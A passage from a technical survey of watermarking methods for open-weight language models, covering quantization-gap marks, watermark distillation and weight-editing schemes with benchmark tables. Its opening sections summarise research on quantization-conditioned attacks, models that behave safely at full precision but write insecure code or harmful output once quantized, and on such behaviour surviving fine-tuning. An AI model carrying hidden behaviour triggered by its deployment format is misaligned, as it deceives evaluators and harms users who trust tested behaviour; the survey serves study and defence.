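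This suggests that a user can remove most of the mark and keep a capable model. But the ability scores seem to come from the INT8 versions. Another merged model refused 76% of harmful requests yet printed the message in 92% of responses, which is very unlikely if both were measured at the same precision. The tests therefore don't show how well the merged models work at full precision, and they don't settle what further pre-training would do.

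### More formats and more durable behaviour

Most later research on the gap concerns security. Like Li and colleagues' reversed version, it involves models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of interval to produce a code-writing model whose code was secure in 82.6% of tests at full precision and in less than 3% at INT8.

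They also showed that one set of weights can control the quantized result in several formats at once. Suppose the example weight rounds to the same value in INT8 anywhere between 0.048 and 0.052, and to the same value in another format anywhere between 0.0495 and 0.056. If the weight stays between 0.0495 and 0.052, its rounded value doesn't change in either format. They used this overlap to cover INT8 and two 4-bit formats, NF4 and FP4. A watermark's owner could in principle use the same method to keep a message out of several quantized versions, or to put the message in all of them.

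Many people run local models in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. Its "k-quant" methods choose the rounding step by optimizing over a block of weights, so changing one weight can affect how its neighbours round. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) explain that this makes exact ranges infeasible to compute, but they found that approximate ranges work well enough across nine k-quant types. *Widening the Gap* (2026) extends the format switch to other widely used methods, including AWQ and GPTQ, so it is no longer limited to simple rounding.

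Behaviour hidden between full-precision and quantized weights can be more durable than Li and colleagues' message. In *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, Dong and colleagues (2025) report a training method that makes harmful behaviour in the quantized model persist after later fine-tuning. The weakness that Li and colleagues found may therefore come partly from how they trained the message. However, Dong and colleagues' method puts the behaviour in the quantized model, so their result does not show that a notice in the full-precision model could last as long.

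*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) uses the gap between full-precision and quantized weights to make a model fail on hardware that its owner has not authorised. Two image classifiers fell to nearly random guessing when they ran at a lower precision than intended. Retraining the models to get around the locks did not restore full accuracy, but in some setups, adding noise to the weights recovered much of the lost performance.

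### Removal without loss of ability

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) measures both how well a repair removes planted behaviour from a quantized model and how it affects the model's ability. The repair compares what each part of the model computes on harmless text before and after quantization, then restores some of the full-precision result. In one test, a quantized Qwen2.5-3B model inserted a planted phrase into 76.4% of its responses, an effect similar to that of Li and colleagues' reversed mark. The repair reduced this rate to zero. Across the attacks tested on this model, the average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 60.7% to 63.7%.

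The score rose because the repair also corrects some of the ordinary rounding error, so removal does not have to harm the model. Another defence, QVec, suppressed the phrase just as completely but lowered the MMLU score by 5.6 points. Seo and colleagues did not test a watermark. Their repair relies on a full-precision model that behaves normally, so it would suit the reversed version of the watermark but not the original, where the full-precision model carries the message.

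### From a two-way switch to nine formats

Li and colleagues' message distinguishes full precision from INT8. In *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, Dai and Fan (2026) built models that can identify which of nine formats they are running in, from 32-bit floating point to 2-bit integers. They placed a special token near the start of every conversation and chose the numbers that represent it so that each format rounds them differently. An added attention head carries the rounding pattern to later tokens, and trained neurons turn it into an answer. Qwen3-1.7B identified the format correctly in 99.9% of trials and Llama-3.2-3B in 98.9%.

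Dai and Fan want models to report problems with their own computation, and they do not propose a watermark. They warn that the same pathway could switch on a hidden behaviour, so an owner could presumably use it to give each format a different mark. Such a mark would depend heavily on the user's software. On three other combinations of hardware and software, the models named the right format in only 44–78% of trials. Their answers were also unreliable for mixed formats such as the popular Q4_K_M, and mostly wrong for formats they had not seen in training. When Dai and Fan left the special token out of the conversation, the two models gave 31 and 48 correct answers out of 216, where guessing would give 24.

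## Training a model to write watermarked text by itself

The message in the quantization gap can warn or obstruct a user, but it leaves no signal in ordinary text. To add such a signal, the owner of an open-weight model can train it to prefer the tokens that a watermarking decoder would have favoured. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called watermark distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a watermarked teacher. The student is usually a copy of the teacher, and the owner releases only the student.

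### Two ways to imitate the teacher

In sampling-based distillation, the teacher writes a large collection of watermarked texts, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. The loss is

L(sampling) = −(1/N) Σ log p_S(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t − 1))

Here N is the number of texts, p_S is the student's probability, and the sum runs over every token x(t) in every text. The loss falls as the student gives higher probabilities to the tokens that the teacher chose. Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as both the teacher and the student, and had the teacher write 640,000 texts of 256 tokens, a total of about 164 million tokens. The student needs only the texts, so it can be a different model with a different vocabulary. Generating the texts is slow because the teacher has to write each one token by token.

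In logit-based distillation, the student reads existing text, and training compares its next-token probabilities with the watermarked teacher's at every position:

L(logit) = (1/N) Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(k) · log(p_T(k) / p_S(k))

The first sum runs over all positions and the second over all tokens k in the vocabulary. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% and the decoder adds 1 to the second token's logit, the probabilities become 47%, 47% and 6%. A student that still gives the original probabilities has a divergence of about 0.12 from the teacher, and training reduces this towards zero.

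The training text for this second method doesn't need a watermark, because the loss ignores which token comes next in the text. Gu and colleagues used ordinary web pages, again about 164 million tokens. However, the owner needs the teacher's full probabilities, and the two models must share a vocabulary so that their probabilities can be compared token by token.

### The first results

The 2023 tests covered the green-list rule, Gumbel sampling and the scheme that takes its random numbers from a secret list. Each student wrote 5,000 passages of 200 tokens. The table reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Each cell lists the AUC for the teacher, the logit-based student and the sampling-based student, in that order.

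| Teacher's watermark | AUC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, same list everywhere, δ = 2 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 17.5 / 17.3 / 20.3 |
| Green list, one preceding token, δ = 2 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 16.5 / 17.6 / 19.2 |
| Green list, one preceding token, δ = 1 | 0.99 / 0.91 / 0.87 | 12.7 / 13.1 / 14.9 |
| Green list, two preceding tokens, δ = 2 | 1.00 / 0.80 / 0.74 | 16.8 / 17.7 / 19.8 |
| Gumbel, two preceding tokens | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.98 | 6.5 / 10.8 / 7.7 |
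| Gumbel, four preceding tokens | 1.00 / 0.58 / 0.65 | 10.7 / 11.8 / 11.9 |
| Secret list, one starting place | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 10.5 / 16.5 / 15.1 |
| Secret list, 256 starting places | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.97 | 10.8 / 11.3 / 11.3 |

Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 11.8 without a watermark and 6.5 with Gumbel sampling. The lower perplexity doesn't mean better writing, since 34% of the three-token sequences in the Gumbel text were repeats, compared with 3% in unmarked text. The student trained on the Gumbel text repeated itself just as much, while the one that learned from probabilities on human text had a repeat rate of 11%.

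A student's watermark can also be weaker than its teacher's even when the student's AUC is 1.00. With one preceding token and δ = 2, the median p-value (the chance that unmarked text would score as high) was 4 in 10^18 for the teacher and 7 in a billion for the logit-based student. Both are low enough to detect the watermark in 200 tokens, but the student's watermark would become undetectable sooner as texts get shorter.

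Unlike Gumbel sampling, which leaves no mark at temperature zero, a distilled Gumbel watermark still works when the decoder always takes the most likely token. The student model has learned the watermark as part of its token probabilities, so always taking the most likely token strengthens it. The median p-value of the logit-based Gumbel student fell from 2 × 10⁻¹² under ordinary sampling to 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ at temperature zero.

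Sampling-based distillation needs only text, so it also works for people the owner never authorised. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, on watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat 7B. The trained model gave harmful answers to 71% of a set of toxic questions, while Llama 2-Chat gave none. Under Llama 2-Chat's detector, the harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002. This is above the threshold of 0.00003 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, but someone using a looser threshold could wrongly attribute the answers to Llama 2-Chat. Gu and colleagues conclude that text watermarks should be used to detect machine-written text, not to attribute it to a particular model.

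### Why students learn some rules badly

A student has no access to the secret key, so it has to learn each green list from examples. If the list depends on one preceding token, Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 lists. With two preceding tokens there are about a billion, and 164 million training tokens can cover at most 16% of them. The hash function also gives unrelated lists to similar contexts, so learning which words are green after "large dog" doesn't help the student predict which are green after "big dog".

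When a student can't determine which list applies, it minimises its loss by predicting the average of the teacher's probabilities over all the lists that might apply. That average isn't skewed towards any particular list, so it carries no detectable mark. For a green-list teacher, it still includes the distortion that δ causes. This would explain why the two-token student had almost the same perplexity as the one-token student, 17.7 against 17.6, but a much weaker watermark. For a distribution-preserving teacher, the average is simply the original model's distribution. This closely matches the result for the logit-based student of the four-token Gumbel scheme, which had an AUC of 0.58 and exactly the same perplexity as the unmarked model.

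The secret list poses a related problem, because it has 256 starting places and ordinary text doesn't show the student where the teacher is in the list. Text the teacher generates follows the list from a single starting place throughout, and Gu and colleagues suggest this is why the sampling-based student did better here.

More training makes the learned watermark easier to detect. When Gu and colleagues trained five times longer on the two-token green-list rule, the median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012, which is still far too weak as evidence to accuse anyone. In their other tests, they saw no sign that learning had levelled off.

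Xue and colleagues found the same difficulty with Llama 3 8B. Their teacher used one preceding token, a green share of 25% and δ = 1. The student's share of green tokens drifted from the teacher's, and the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.84. Raising δ to 2 brought the student's AUC back to 0.99, but perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.0, compared with 3.6 for the unmarked model. A watermarking decoder reached an AUC above 0.9 with a perplexity below 4.5.

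With two preceding tokens and δ = 2, their student reached an AUC of 0.54, well below the 0.80 and 0.74 that Gu and colleagues reported, possibly because Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times as large as Llama 2's, so there are about sixteen times as many token pairs to learn. Watermarks that use fewer preceding tokens are easier to learn but less secure. If a watermark uses none, its list never changes and is the easiest for an outsider to reconstruct.

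### Costs in later tests

The 2023 study measured quality only by perplexity and repetition. *Mark Your LLM* added five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and compared distilled watermarks with a trigger. The green-list rule used one preceding token and δ = 2, and Gumbel sampling used two preceding tokens. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Watermark | Average benchmark score | Perplexity | Repeated three-token sequences |
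|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 5.70 | 4% |
| Trigger | 72.0% | 6.72 | 5% |
| Green list, logit-based | 70.8% | 7.25 | 5% |
| Green list, sampling-based | 70.0% | 9.11 | 33% |
| Gumbel, logit-based | 70.0% | 7.71 | 6% |
| Gumbel, sampling-based | 69.5% | 11.45 | 33% |

The distilled watermarks lowered performance by two to three percentage points, compared with about one for the trigger. This difference is plausible, since a trigger changes the response to a rare input while a distilled watermark changes almost every prediction. The repetition in the sampling-based green-list student is harder to explain. Gu and colleagues found a repetition rate of only 4% for the same rule in Llama 2 7B, so the problem may come from how the later study generated its training texts.

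The study also tested the watermarks as evidence of ownership by pooling many texts from a suspect model, which helps when the signal in each text is weak. After full instruction tuning, the p-value for single texts from the logit-based green-list student of Llama 2 7B rose from 3 in 10 billion to 0.008, which is too high for a confident judgement about one essay. The pooled test still found very strong evidence of the watermark. With LoRA instead of full tuning, the single-text p-value rose only to 4 in 10 million. After full continued pre-training, neither test detected the watermark.

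That loss depended partly on the language of the new data. When the researchers distilled a watermark into a model in several languages and then continued training it in one of them, the watermark weakened most in that language and remained partly detectable in the others. They suggest placing ownership marks in languages that few people use for fine-tuning.

In a more recent comparison, Bakshi and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into Llama 2 7B and could detect it in 98.6% of news passages at a false positive rate of 1%. When they compared methods at a perplexity of about 13.3, detection fell to roughly half. Code leaves few free choices for any text watermark, and distillation loses much of the signal that remains. On Python code, at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector identified 13% of texts from the distilled Llama 2 and 20% from a distilled Mistral 7B, compared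 with 49% and 41% when the models used a watermarking decoder instead.

### Adjusting the detector to what the student learned

Part of the loss arises because the student has learned an approximation of the rule, while the detector tests for the exact rule. Bakshi and colleagues' likelihood comparison avoids this mismatch by measuring the preferences the student acquired. Detection improved when they used it in place of the detectors that came with other methods, including distillation. However, the owner loses the exact false positive rate that the green-token count provides.

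Xue and colleagues go further and let the rule itself change during training. Their method, OpenMark, is the main text watermark on their OpenMarkX platform. It replaces the hash function with two networks. A fixed embedding model turns the ten preceding words into a list of numbers that reflects their meaning, and a small trainable network, M, turns those numbers into a score between −1 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The teacher multiplies the scores by δ and adds them to its logits:

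p_T = softmax(l + δ · M(c))

Here l is the original model's logits and c is the embedded context. The student minimises the KL divergence from this teacher, as in logit-based distillation, but M is also trained to reduce that divergence. This shifts the rule towards patterns that are easy for the student to learn.

Left alone, M would take the easiest way out and set every score to zero. The teacher would then be the unmarked model, which the student already matches perfectly. The loss for M therefore includes three penalties:

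L(M) = L(sim) + λ2 · [A + B + C]

- A = Σ over tokens of |the token's average score across contexts|
- B = Σ over contexts of |the average score across the vocabulary|
- C = λ1 · Σ max(0, ε − |score|), over all contexts and tokens

L(sim) is the average divergence between teacher and student, and λ1 and λ2 set the weight of the penalties. A stops M from always favouring the same words, which would distort the writing and could flag people who often use those words. B makes the raised and lowered scores in each context cancel out. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so without B, M could produce large scores that mark nothing. C keeps the signal from vanishing by penalising any score closer to zero than ε. If ε were 0.5, a score of 0.2 would add 0.3 to the sum, and a score of −0.7 would add nothing.

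With these penalties, about half the tokens are favoured in each context. An owner can favour fewer tokens by giving positive scores more weight in A and B. A weight of three, for example, leads to about one favoured token for every three disfavoured ones.

The detector applies the finished M to the text and averages the scores of the tokens that appear. It needs neither the prompt nor the language model. On Llama 3 8B, Xue and colleagues compared OpenMark with three distilled watermarks:

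| Method | TPR at 1% FPR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Secret list, distilled | 0.54 | 5.0 |
| Green list, distilled | 0.83 | 4.9 |
| Green list, distilled into selected weights | 0.84 | 6.2 |
| OpenMark | 0.92 | 4.2 |

Across three models, OpenMark's perplexity was on average 20.5% lower than that of the distilled green list. Scores on four reasoning benchmarks fell by at most 0.43 percentage points. But in a test with a Llama 3.1 8B agent, the detector found the watermark in 82% of final answers and task accuracy dropped by a relative 8.4%, so watermarking can reduce accuracy more when the model has to complete several steps correctly.

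Joint training accounts for only part of the improvement. When Xue and colleagues replaced M with a separately trained, fixed neural rule, detection was 0.86 and perplexity 4.6. Both are better than with the distilled green list, probably because a rule based on meaning treats similar contexts alike, so the student can generalise it.

They also offer a proof that the joint method beats a fixed rule, but the experiments are better evidence. The proof assumes that no student can reduce its error on the fixed rule below some positive limit, which is much of what needs to be proved. Gu and colleagues found that longer training brought steady gains, which suggests that the limit may be lower than it looks.

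With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the detector flagged 1.06% of new human texts, 1.28% of texts from the unmarked Llama and 0.82% of texts from Qwen3-4B. Xue and colleagues also marked three models separately. Each detector flagged 91–92% of its own model's texts and at most 1.3% of the texts from the other two, so an owner can tell several released models apart. But each additional mark requires another training run, which would be expensive for an owner who wanted a different mark for every customer.

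### Reinforcement learning with a trained detector

Xu, Yao and Liu (2024), in *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, start without any rule. They train a second language model as the detector and let the two models work out a signal between them. The goal is to minimise the average of

D(x, y) − D(x, y′) + λ · R

where x is a prompt, y is a human response, y′ is the model's response and D is the detector's score. R penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Training alternates between two steps:

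1. The detector stays fixed while the model writes responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.
2. The model stays fixed while the detector learns to score its latest responses above human ones.

Companies already use reinforcement learning with a reward model to align language models with human preferences. Xu and colleagues propose adding the detector as a second reward in that stage, so the main extra work is training the detector.

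They report an AUC of 0.9985 for news text from OPT-1.3B and 0.9989 for Llama 2 7B. The green-list decoder scored 0.9698 and 0.9509 in the same tests. But a detector they trained on the unmodified models, which had no watermark, already reached 0.982 and 0.9963, so much of the performance comes from recognising machine-written text. Modifying the model helped most when the detector had to catch nearly all of the model's text. To catch 99% of OPT's texts, the detector wrongly flagged 34.6% of human texts before the model was modified and 0.9% afterwards.

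Such a detector can be less accurate when the unmarked text comes from another model. When Llama 2 wrote the unmarked texts instead of people, the AUC of OPT's detector on news text fell to 0.9053. Adding Llama text to the training data restored it to 0.9994, but an owner can't collect examples from every model people might use. The detector also takes the prompt as input, and a teacher checking a suspicious essay doesn't have the prompt.

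Xu and colleagues present adaptability as a strength, because the owner can add new kinds of paraphrase to the training data. This has limited value after an open-weight model is released, because the owner can retrain the detector but cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

Two later groups failed to get usable results from the method. Gloaguen and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they could not train it to sufficient text quality. Bakshi and colleagues found that the model either wrote repetitive sequences or had an unacceptably low detection rate. The training rewards whatever the detector recognises, and repetition is easy to recognise. The original evaluation measured the quality of news text by perplexity, which repetition can lower. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, so the original results may still be right, but the two failures make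 the method a poor choice for an owner today. *MarkTune* (2025) also uses a detection score as a reward, but the score comes from a fixed statistical test instead of a detector that changes during training.

### Transferring a watermark to a fine-tuned model

Most distillation experiments start from a general-purpose base model. In *WAPITI*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to make a watermarked mathematics model from Llama 2 7B. They distilled a watermark into the finished mathematics model, fine-tuned a watermarked base model on mathematics, and trained the base model on watermarked solutions. In every case, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped to nearly zero and the watermark was barely detectable.

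The third approach had too little training data. Chen and colleagues estimate that a student needs about 320,000 watermarked samples, but GSM8K has only about 7,300 training problems, and the teacher solved 40% of them. The watermarked solutions were also worse than the originals, with faulty steps or random repetition even when the final answer was right.

WAPITI avoids distilling the fine-tuned model. The owner distils a watermark into the base model once, subtracts the original base weights from the watermarked ones, and adds the difference to the fine-tuned model:

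θ(marked, fine-tuned) = θ(fine-tuned) + λ · [θ(marked, base) − θ(base)]

Each θ is a full set of weights, and λ controls the strength. If distillation moved one base weight from 0.050 to 0.053, and the same weight is 0.047 in the mathematics model, then λ = 1 raises it to 0.050. The owner can use one distillation for every fine-tuned version of the base model and can change λ without further training.

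The method assumes that the difference has the same effect in both models. To support this, Chen and colleagues compared short token sequences in 640,000 generated samples. The base and mathematics models' outputs were more alike with the watermark than without it, as one would expect if the same key favours the same sequences in both. They also found that the weight changes from fine-tuning and from watermarking are nearly orthogonal (their dot product is close to zero), and take this as a sign that the two don't interfere. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with billions of dimensions. The derivation also needs a strong assumption about how the model's output curves as its weights change.

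In tests on the Llama 2 7B and Pythia 1.4B families, WAPITI reached an AUC of 0.92 with nearly unchanged scores on the fine-tuned tasks. This clearly improves on the three failed approaches. OpenMark's 0.92 is a detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, so the two figures are not comparable. An AUC of 0.92 means that a randomly chosen human text scores higher than a randomly chosen watermarked one about one time in twelve, so a threshold strict enough to rarely flag human text would probably miss many watermarked texts.

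Chen and colleagues also argue that WAPITI resists removal because someone who fine-tunes the model on unmarked text would damage the skill that made it worth using. The argument holds for general web text but is less convincing when the unmarked text teaches the same skill.

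## Editing weights directly so that ordinary sampling carries a signal

Distillation needs hundreds of thousands of training texts because the student must learn the watermark's rule from examples. The owner already knows the rule, so calculating a change to the weights and adding it directly is less demanding. Any ordinary decoder then produces watermarked text, as it does with a distilled model. Of the four schemes in this group, only MarkTune goes on to train the language model, which took 8 to 14 hours in its tests.

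### Noise on the output biases

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, proposed the simplest scheme. It applies to models whose final layer adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's logit:

l(k) = b(k) + Σ U(k, i) · h(i)

Here b(k) is the bias of token k, U is the final matrix and h is the hidden state. For every token in the vocabulary, the owner draws a random number Δ(k) from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and adds it to b(k). The list of Δ values is the key. A Δ of 0.7 makes a token about twice as likely relative to an unchanged token, and a Δ of −0.7 makes it about half as likely.

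To check a text, the owner adds up the Δ values of the distinct tokens in it:

Score = Σ Δ(k), over the distinct tokens k in the text

Each distinct token counts once, so a word repeated many times cannot dominate the score. If a text has m distinct tokens and its writer did not know the key, the score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ε√m. Marked text scores higher. When the model chooses among many equally likely tokens, the chosen token's Δ averages ε², so with ε = 0.8 and 100 distinct tokens, the score would be about 64, or eight standard deviations above zero.

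Real text leaves much less choice. If only 20 of the 100 tokens were free choices, the expected score would be 12.8, or 1.6 standard deviations, and the detector would miss most such texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

The detector uses the size of each Δ as well as its sign. When Christ and colleagues counted only the tokens with a positive Δ, as a green-list detector would, they detected far fewer texts. They also describe a second detector for owners who can obtain the suspect model's weights. It multiplies each bias's change from the original by the corresponding Δ and sums the results.

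Christ and colleagues tested the text detector on responses of up to 300 tokens from OPT-1.3B. At false positive rates of 1% and 5%, it found at least 80% of marked responses when ε was 0.5 or more. But the responses came from only three prompts, the openings of a story, an essay and a Python script, and the count left out responses with fewer than 20 distinct tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct graded the quality of the texts out of 100. Unmarked text averaged 60, and the paper reports similar grades for marked text.

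Their theory guarantees little for short texts with a weak mark. The chance of a missed detection is at most exp(−ε⁴m), where m is the number of distinct tokens. For ε = 0.3, this bound is still about 0.36 at 125 distinct tokens, and most of their responses had fewer than 100.

Δ(k) is the same in every context, so the scheme amounts to a single green list with graded values. Bakshi and colleagues think outsiders could reconstruct it.

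### Noise inside one weight matrix

In *GaussMark*, Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025) add the noise deeper in the network. The owner picks one weight matrix in one feed-forward layer and adds a normally distributed random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to each of its weights. These numbers, written ξ, are the key. The matrices they used have 25 to 58 million weights. They also tried the final matrix, but there the noise was either almost undetectable or damaged the text unacceptably.

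No single token has its own noise value in this scheme, so the detector needs another way to connect the text to the key. It runs the text through the original, unmarked model and computes the gradient g, which shows how a small change in each weight of the chosen matrix would affect the text's log-probability. It then calculates

ψ = Σ ξ(i) · g(i) / (σ · ‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The numerator estimates how much the noise raised the text's log-probability. Text from the marked model tends to score high because the model favours whatever the noise has made more likely.

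For a matrix with three weights, σ might be 0.01, the noise (0.012, −0.004, 0.009) and the gradient (2, −1, 2). The numerator is then 0.046. The gradient's length is 3, so ψ is 0.046 / (0.01 × 3), or about 1.5.

For any unmarked text, ψ follows a standard normal distribution. The owner drew the noise independently of the text and its gradient, so the numerator is a sum of independent normal numbers, each multiplied by a constant. That sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖g‖, and dividing by σ‖g‖ makes the standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%, because a standard normal number exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time. The example above, at 1.5, falls below this threshold.

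This argument doesn't depend on who wrote the text, how repetitive it is or whether its tokens are independent. GaussMark therefore doesn't require a representative sample of human text or the independent trials that a green-list detector assumes.

However, the 1% is an average over all possible keys. An owner uses the same key for every text, and the false positive rate for that key could be higher. The score of Christ and colleagues, which also becomes standard normal when divided by ε√m, shows how this could happen. Suppose a text has 100 distinct tokens, and 40 of them, such as "the" and "of", occur in almost every English text. Their Δ values shift the scores of all these texts in the same direction. For roughly one key in 40, this would raise the false positive rate from 1% to 8% or more. An owner can guard against such a key by testing it on human texts before releasing the model.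 For GaussMark's statistic, the evidence so far is reassuring, as *MarkTune* reports that its detector flagged marked texts at close to the intended rate when it checked them with the wrong keys.

Block and colleagues found hardly any loss of quality. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.1% on GSM8K with the watermark and 63.0% without it. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 70.9% with the watermark and 70.1% without it. GPT-4o judged the watermarked model's answers better than the unmarked model's 45% of the time, compared with 46% to 54% when it compared the unmarked model with itself. Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini showed no significant loss on any of the three tests.

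These scores are good partly because Block and colleagues tried many layers, matrices and noise levels, discarded those that lowered the scores, and kept the most detectable of the rest. They did not select for perplexity on real news text, which measures how well a model predicts human writing, and there Llama got slightly worse, going from about 8.8 to 9.3.

A variant of the scheme limits the rise to about 8.9 by adding noise only to the parts of the matrix that matter least to its output. Block and colleagues found that this variant tolerates more noise but is less robust to text edits.

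According to the GaussMark paper, the method needs longer texts than some decoding-based schemes. Phi-3.5-mini was the hardest of the tested models to mark, probably because its instruction tuning leaves it with fewer plausible words at each step.

### Training the model towards a stronger mark

More noise makes GaussMark easier to detect, up to a point, but also moves the model further from the original. In an idealised case, *MarkTune* shows that for small σ the typical score grows in proportion to σ√d, where d is the number of marked weights, while the upper limit on the average divergence from the original model grows in proportion to σ²d. Doubling the score therefore quadruples that limit. In the paper's GaussMark tests, the noise was about as large as the original weights in Qwen3-4B-Base and 20% larger than them in Llama 2 7B. The models still worked because only one matrix had changed.

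MarkTune, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, starts with about two thirds of that noise and then strengthens the mark by reinforcement learning. Training maximises

J = average of ψ(y) − λ · L(quality)

where y is a text the model has just written, ψ is GaussMark's statistic and λ sets the weight of the quality term. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. The key and the original model stay fixed. Unmarked text remains independent of the key, so the threshold of 2.33 still gives a false positive rate of 1%.

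MarkTune's main design choice is its quality term. Reinforcement learning for language models usually penalises any move away from the original model, but strengthening the watermark requires such a move, so the penalty would work against the reward. MarkTune instead penalises the model for predicting human text badly, or for diverging from a larger model of the same family. In a simplified mathematical setting, penalising divergence from the larger model has the same effect as adding GaussMark's noise to that larger, better model.

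These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on 200-token news texts:

| Version | TPR at 1% FPR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 4.92 |
| GaussMark | 78.8% | 5.16 |
| Trained, no quality term | 99.2% | 5.88 |
| Trained, kept near the original model, quality matched | 79.6% | 5.09 |
| Trained, kept near the original model, detection matched | 94.0% | 5.46 |
| Trained, kept near human text (the default) | 96.4% | 5.04 |
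| As the default, but without the initial noise | 95.2% | 6.21 |

Keeping the model near the original brought almost no gain over GaussMark at similar quality, which supports the argument against the usual penalty. Without the initial noise (last row), the model learned to earn the reward with repetitive text, and 16% of its three-token sequences were repeats, compared with 3% for the default.

In a control test, training the unmarked model on the same human text, without the reward, left its perplexity at 4.97, slightly worse than before. This rules out the possibility that the text improved the model and so offset any loss of quality from the watermark.

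MarkTune was also more detectable than GaussMark on answers to open-ended questions, where detection rose from 73.4% to 94.2% for Qwen and from 62.2% to 93.0% for Llama 2. On news text, the mark in Llama 2 was almost as detectable as SynthID-Text, at 98.2% against 99.4%, with nearly equal perplexity. MarkTune therefore removes most of the gap in detection between a mark in the weights and a good decoding-based watermark, at least for these small base models. Training took about 8 hours for Qwen and 13.5 hours for Llama 2 on four H200 GPUs, and the owner would have to repeat it for each key.

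### A green list inside the final matrix

OpenStamp, the scheme by Bakshi and colleagues, returns to the final layer but makes the favoured tokens depend on the context. It adds an offset to the final matrix, which the paper calls the unembedding matrix. The logits become

l = (U + G · S · P) · h

The three added matrices act on the hidden state h from right to left:

- P rearranges the hidden state so that contexts with similar meanings end up close together. The owner trains it on 1.5 million text samples to reproduce the similarities that a separate embedding model finds between them.
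- S turns the result into 254 numbers, one for each of 254 green lists, which show how strongly each list applies. To build it, the owner sorts hidden states into clusters and fits S to predict the cluster.
- G contains the lists themselves. Its entry for a token and a list is δ if the token is green in that list and 0 otherwise. A secret seed decides which quarter of the vocabulary is green in each list.

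In practice, S applies a mixture of the lists. If the first three lists apply with strengths of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a token is green in the first and third, its logit rises by 0.8δ. Ideally, S would select only one list, and the model would then behave like one with a green-list decoder.

Multiplying similar hidden states by the same matrix gives similar results, so a matrix could not reproduce the original green-list rule, whose hash function assigns unrelated lists to nearly identical contexts. Bakshi and colleagues use this property, since a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should also keep roughly the same green lists. The product G · S · P has the same dimensions as U, so the owner can add it to U and release a model of the same size and speed as before.

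Because the lists are mixed, counting green tokens works poorly. The detector instead compares the text's probability under the two versions of the model:

LLR = (1/T) Σ log [p_marked(x(t)) / p_original(x(t))]

LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio. The sum runs over the T tokens of the text, and each probability is conditional on the tokens before x(t). A token with a probability of 12% in the marked model and 10% in the original adds log 1.2, or about 0.18, to the sum. In one test, at a false positive rate of 1%, counting green tokens detected 86% of marked texts and the likelihood ratio detected 100%.

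On Llama 2 7B, OpenStamp reached a detection rate of at least 99.9% for 200-token news texts, with a perplexity of about 13.3. On four other models, it detected every marked text at a false positive rate of 1%. Bakshi and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minimal, but the perplexity of these four models rose noticeably:

| Model | Unmarked | OpenStamp | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.8 | 19.3 | 15% |
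| Phi-4 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 | 15.9 | 21% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 20.3 | 29.9 | 48% |

Marked and unmarked versions of Llama 2 7B did equally well on three benchmarks, ARC-C, BoolQ and HellaSwag. The model chooses between given answers in all three, so these tests would reveal damage to its knowledge more readily than damage to its writing.

### Disagreements between the tests

None of the main comparisons in these papers includes all four schemes, but two papers tested several of them on Llama 2 7B with 200-token news texts and a false positive rate of 1%. Both measured perplexity with Llama-2-13B, but their texts and prompts differed, so perplexities can't be compared across the two columns.

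| Watermark | Detection (perplexity) in *MarkTune* | Detection in Bakshi and colleagues' test, perplexity about 13.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 58.2% (7.04) | 45–55% |
| Noise on output biases | – | About 87% |
| GaussMark | 71.2% (6.78) | 45–55% |
| MarkTune | 98.2% (6.75) | – |
| OpenStamp | – | At least 99.9% |

GaussMark does much worse here than its original paper suggests. One reason is that Block and colleagues mainly report results at a false positive rate of 5%, where detection is easier. They also tested different models, with only Mistral 7B in common.

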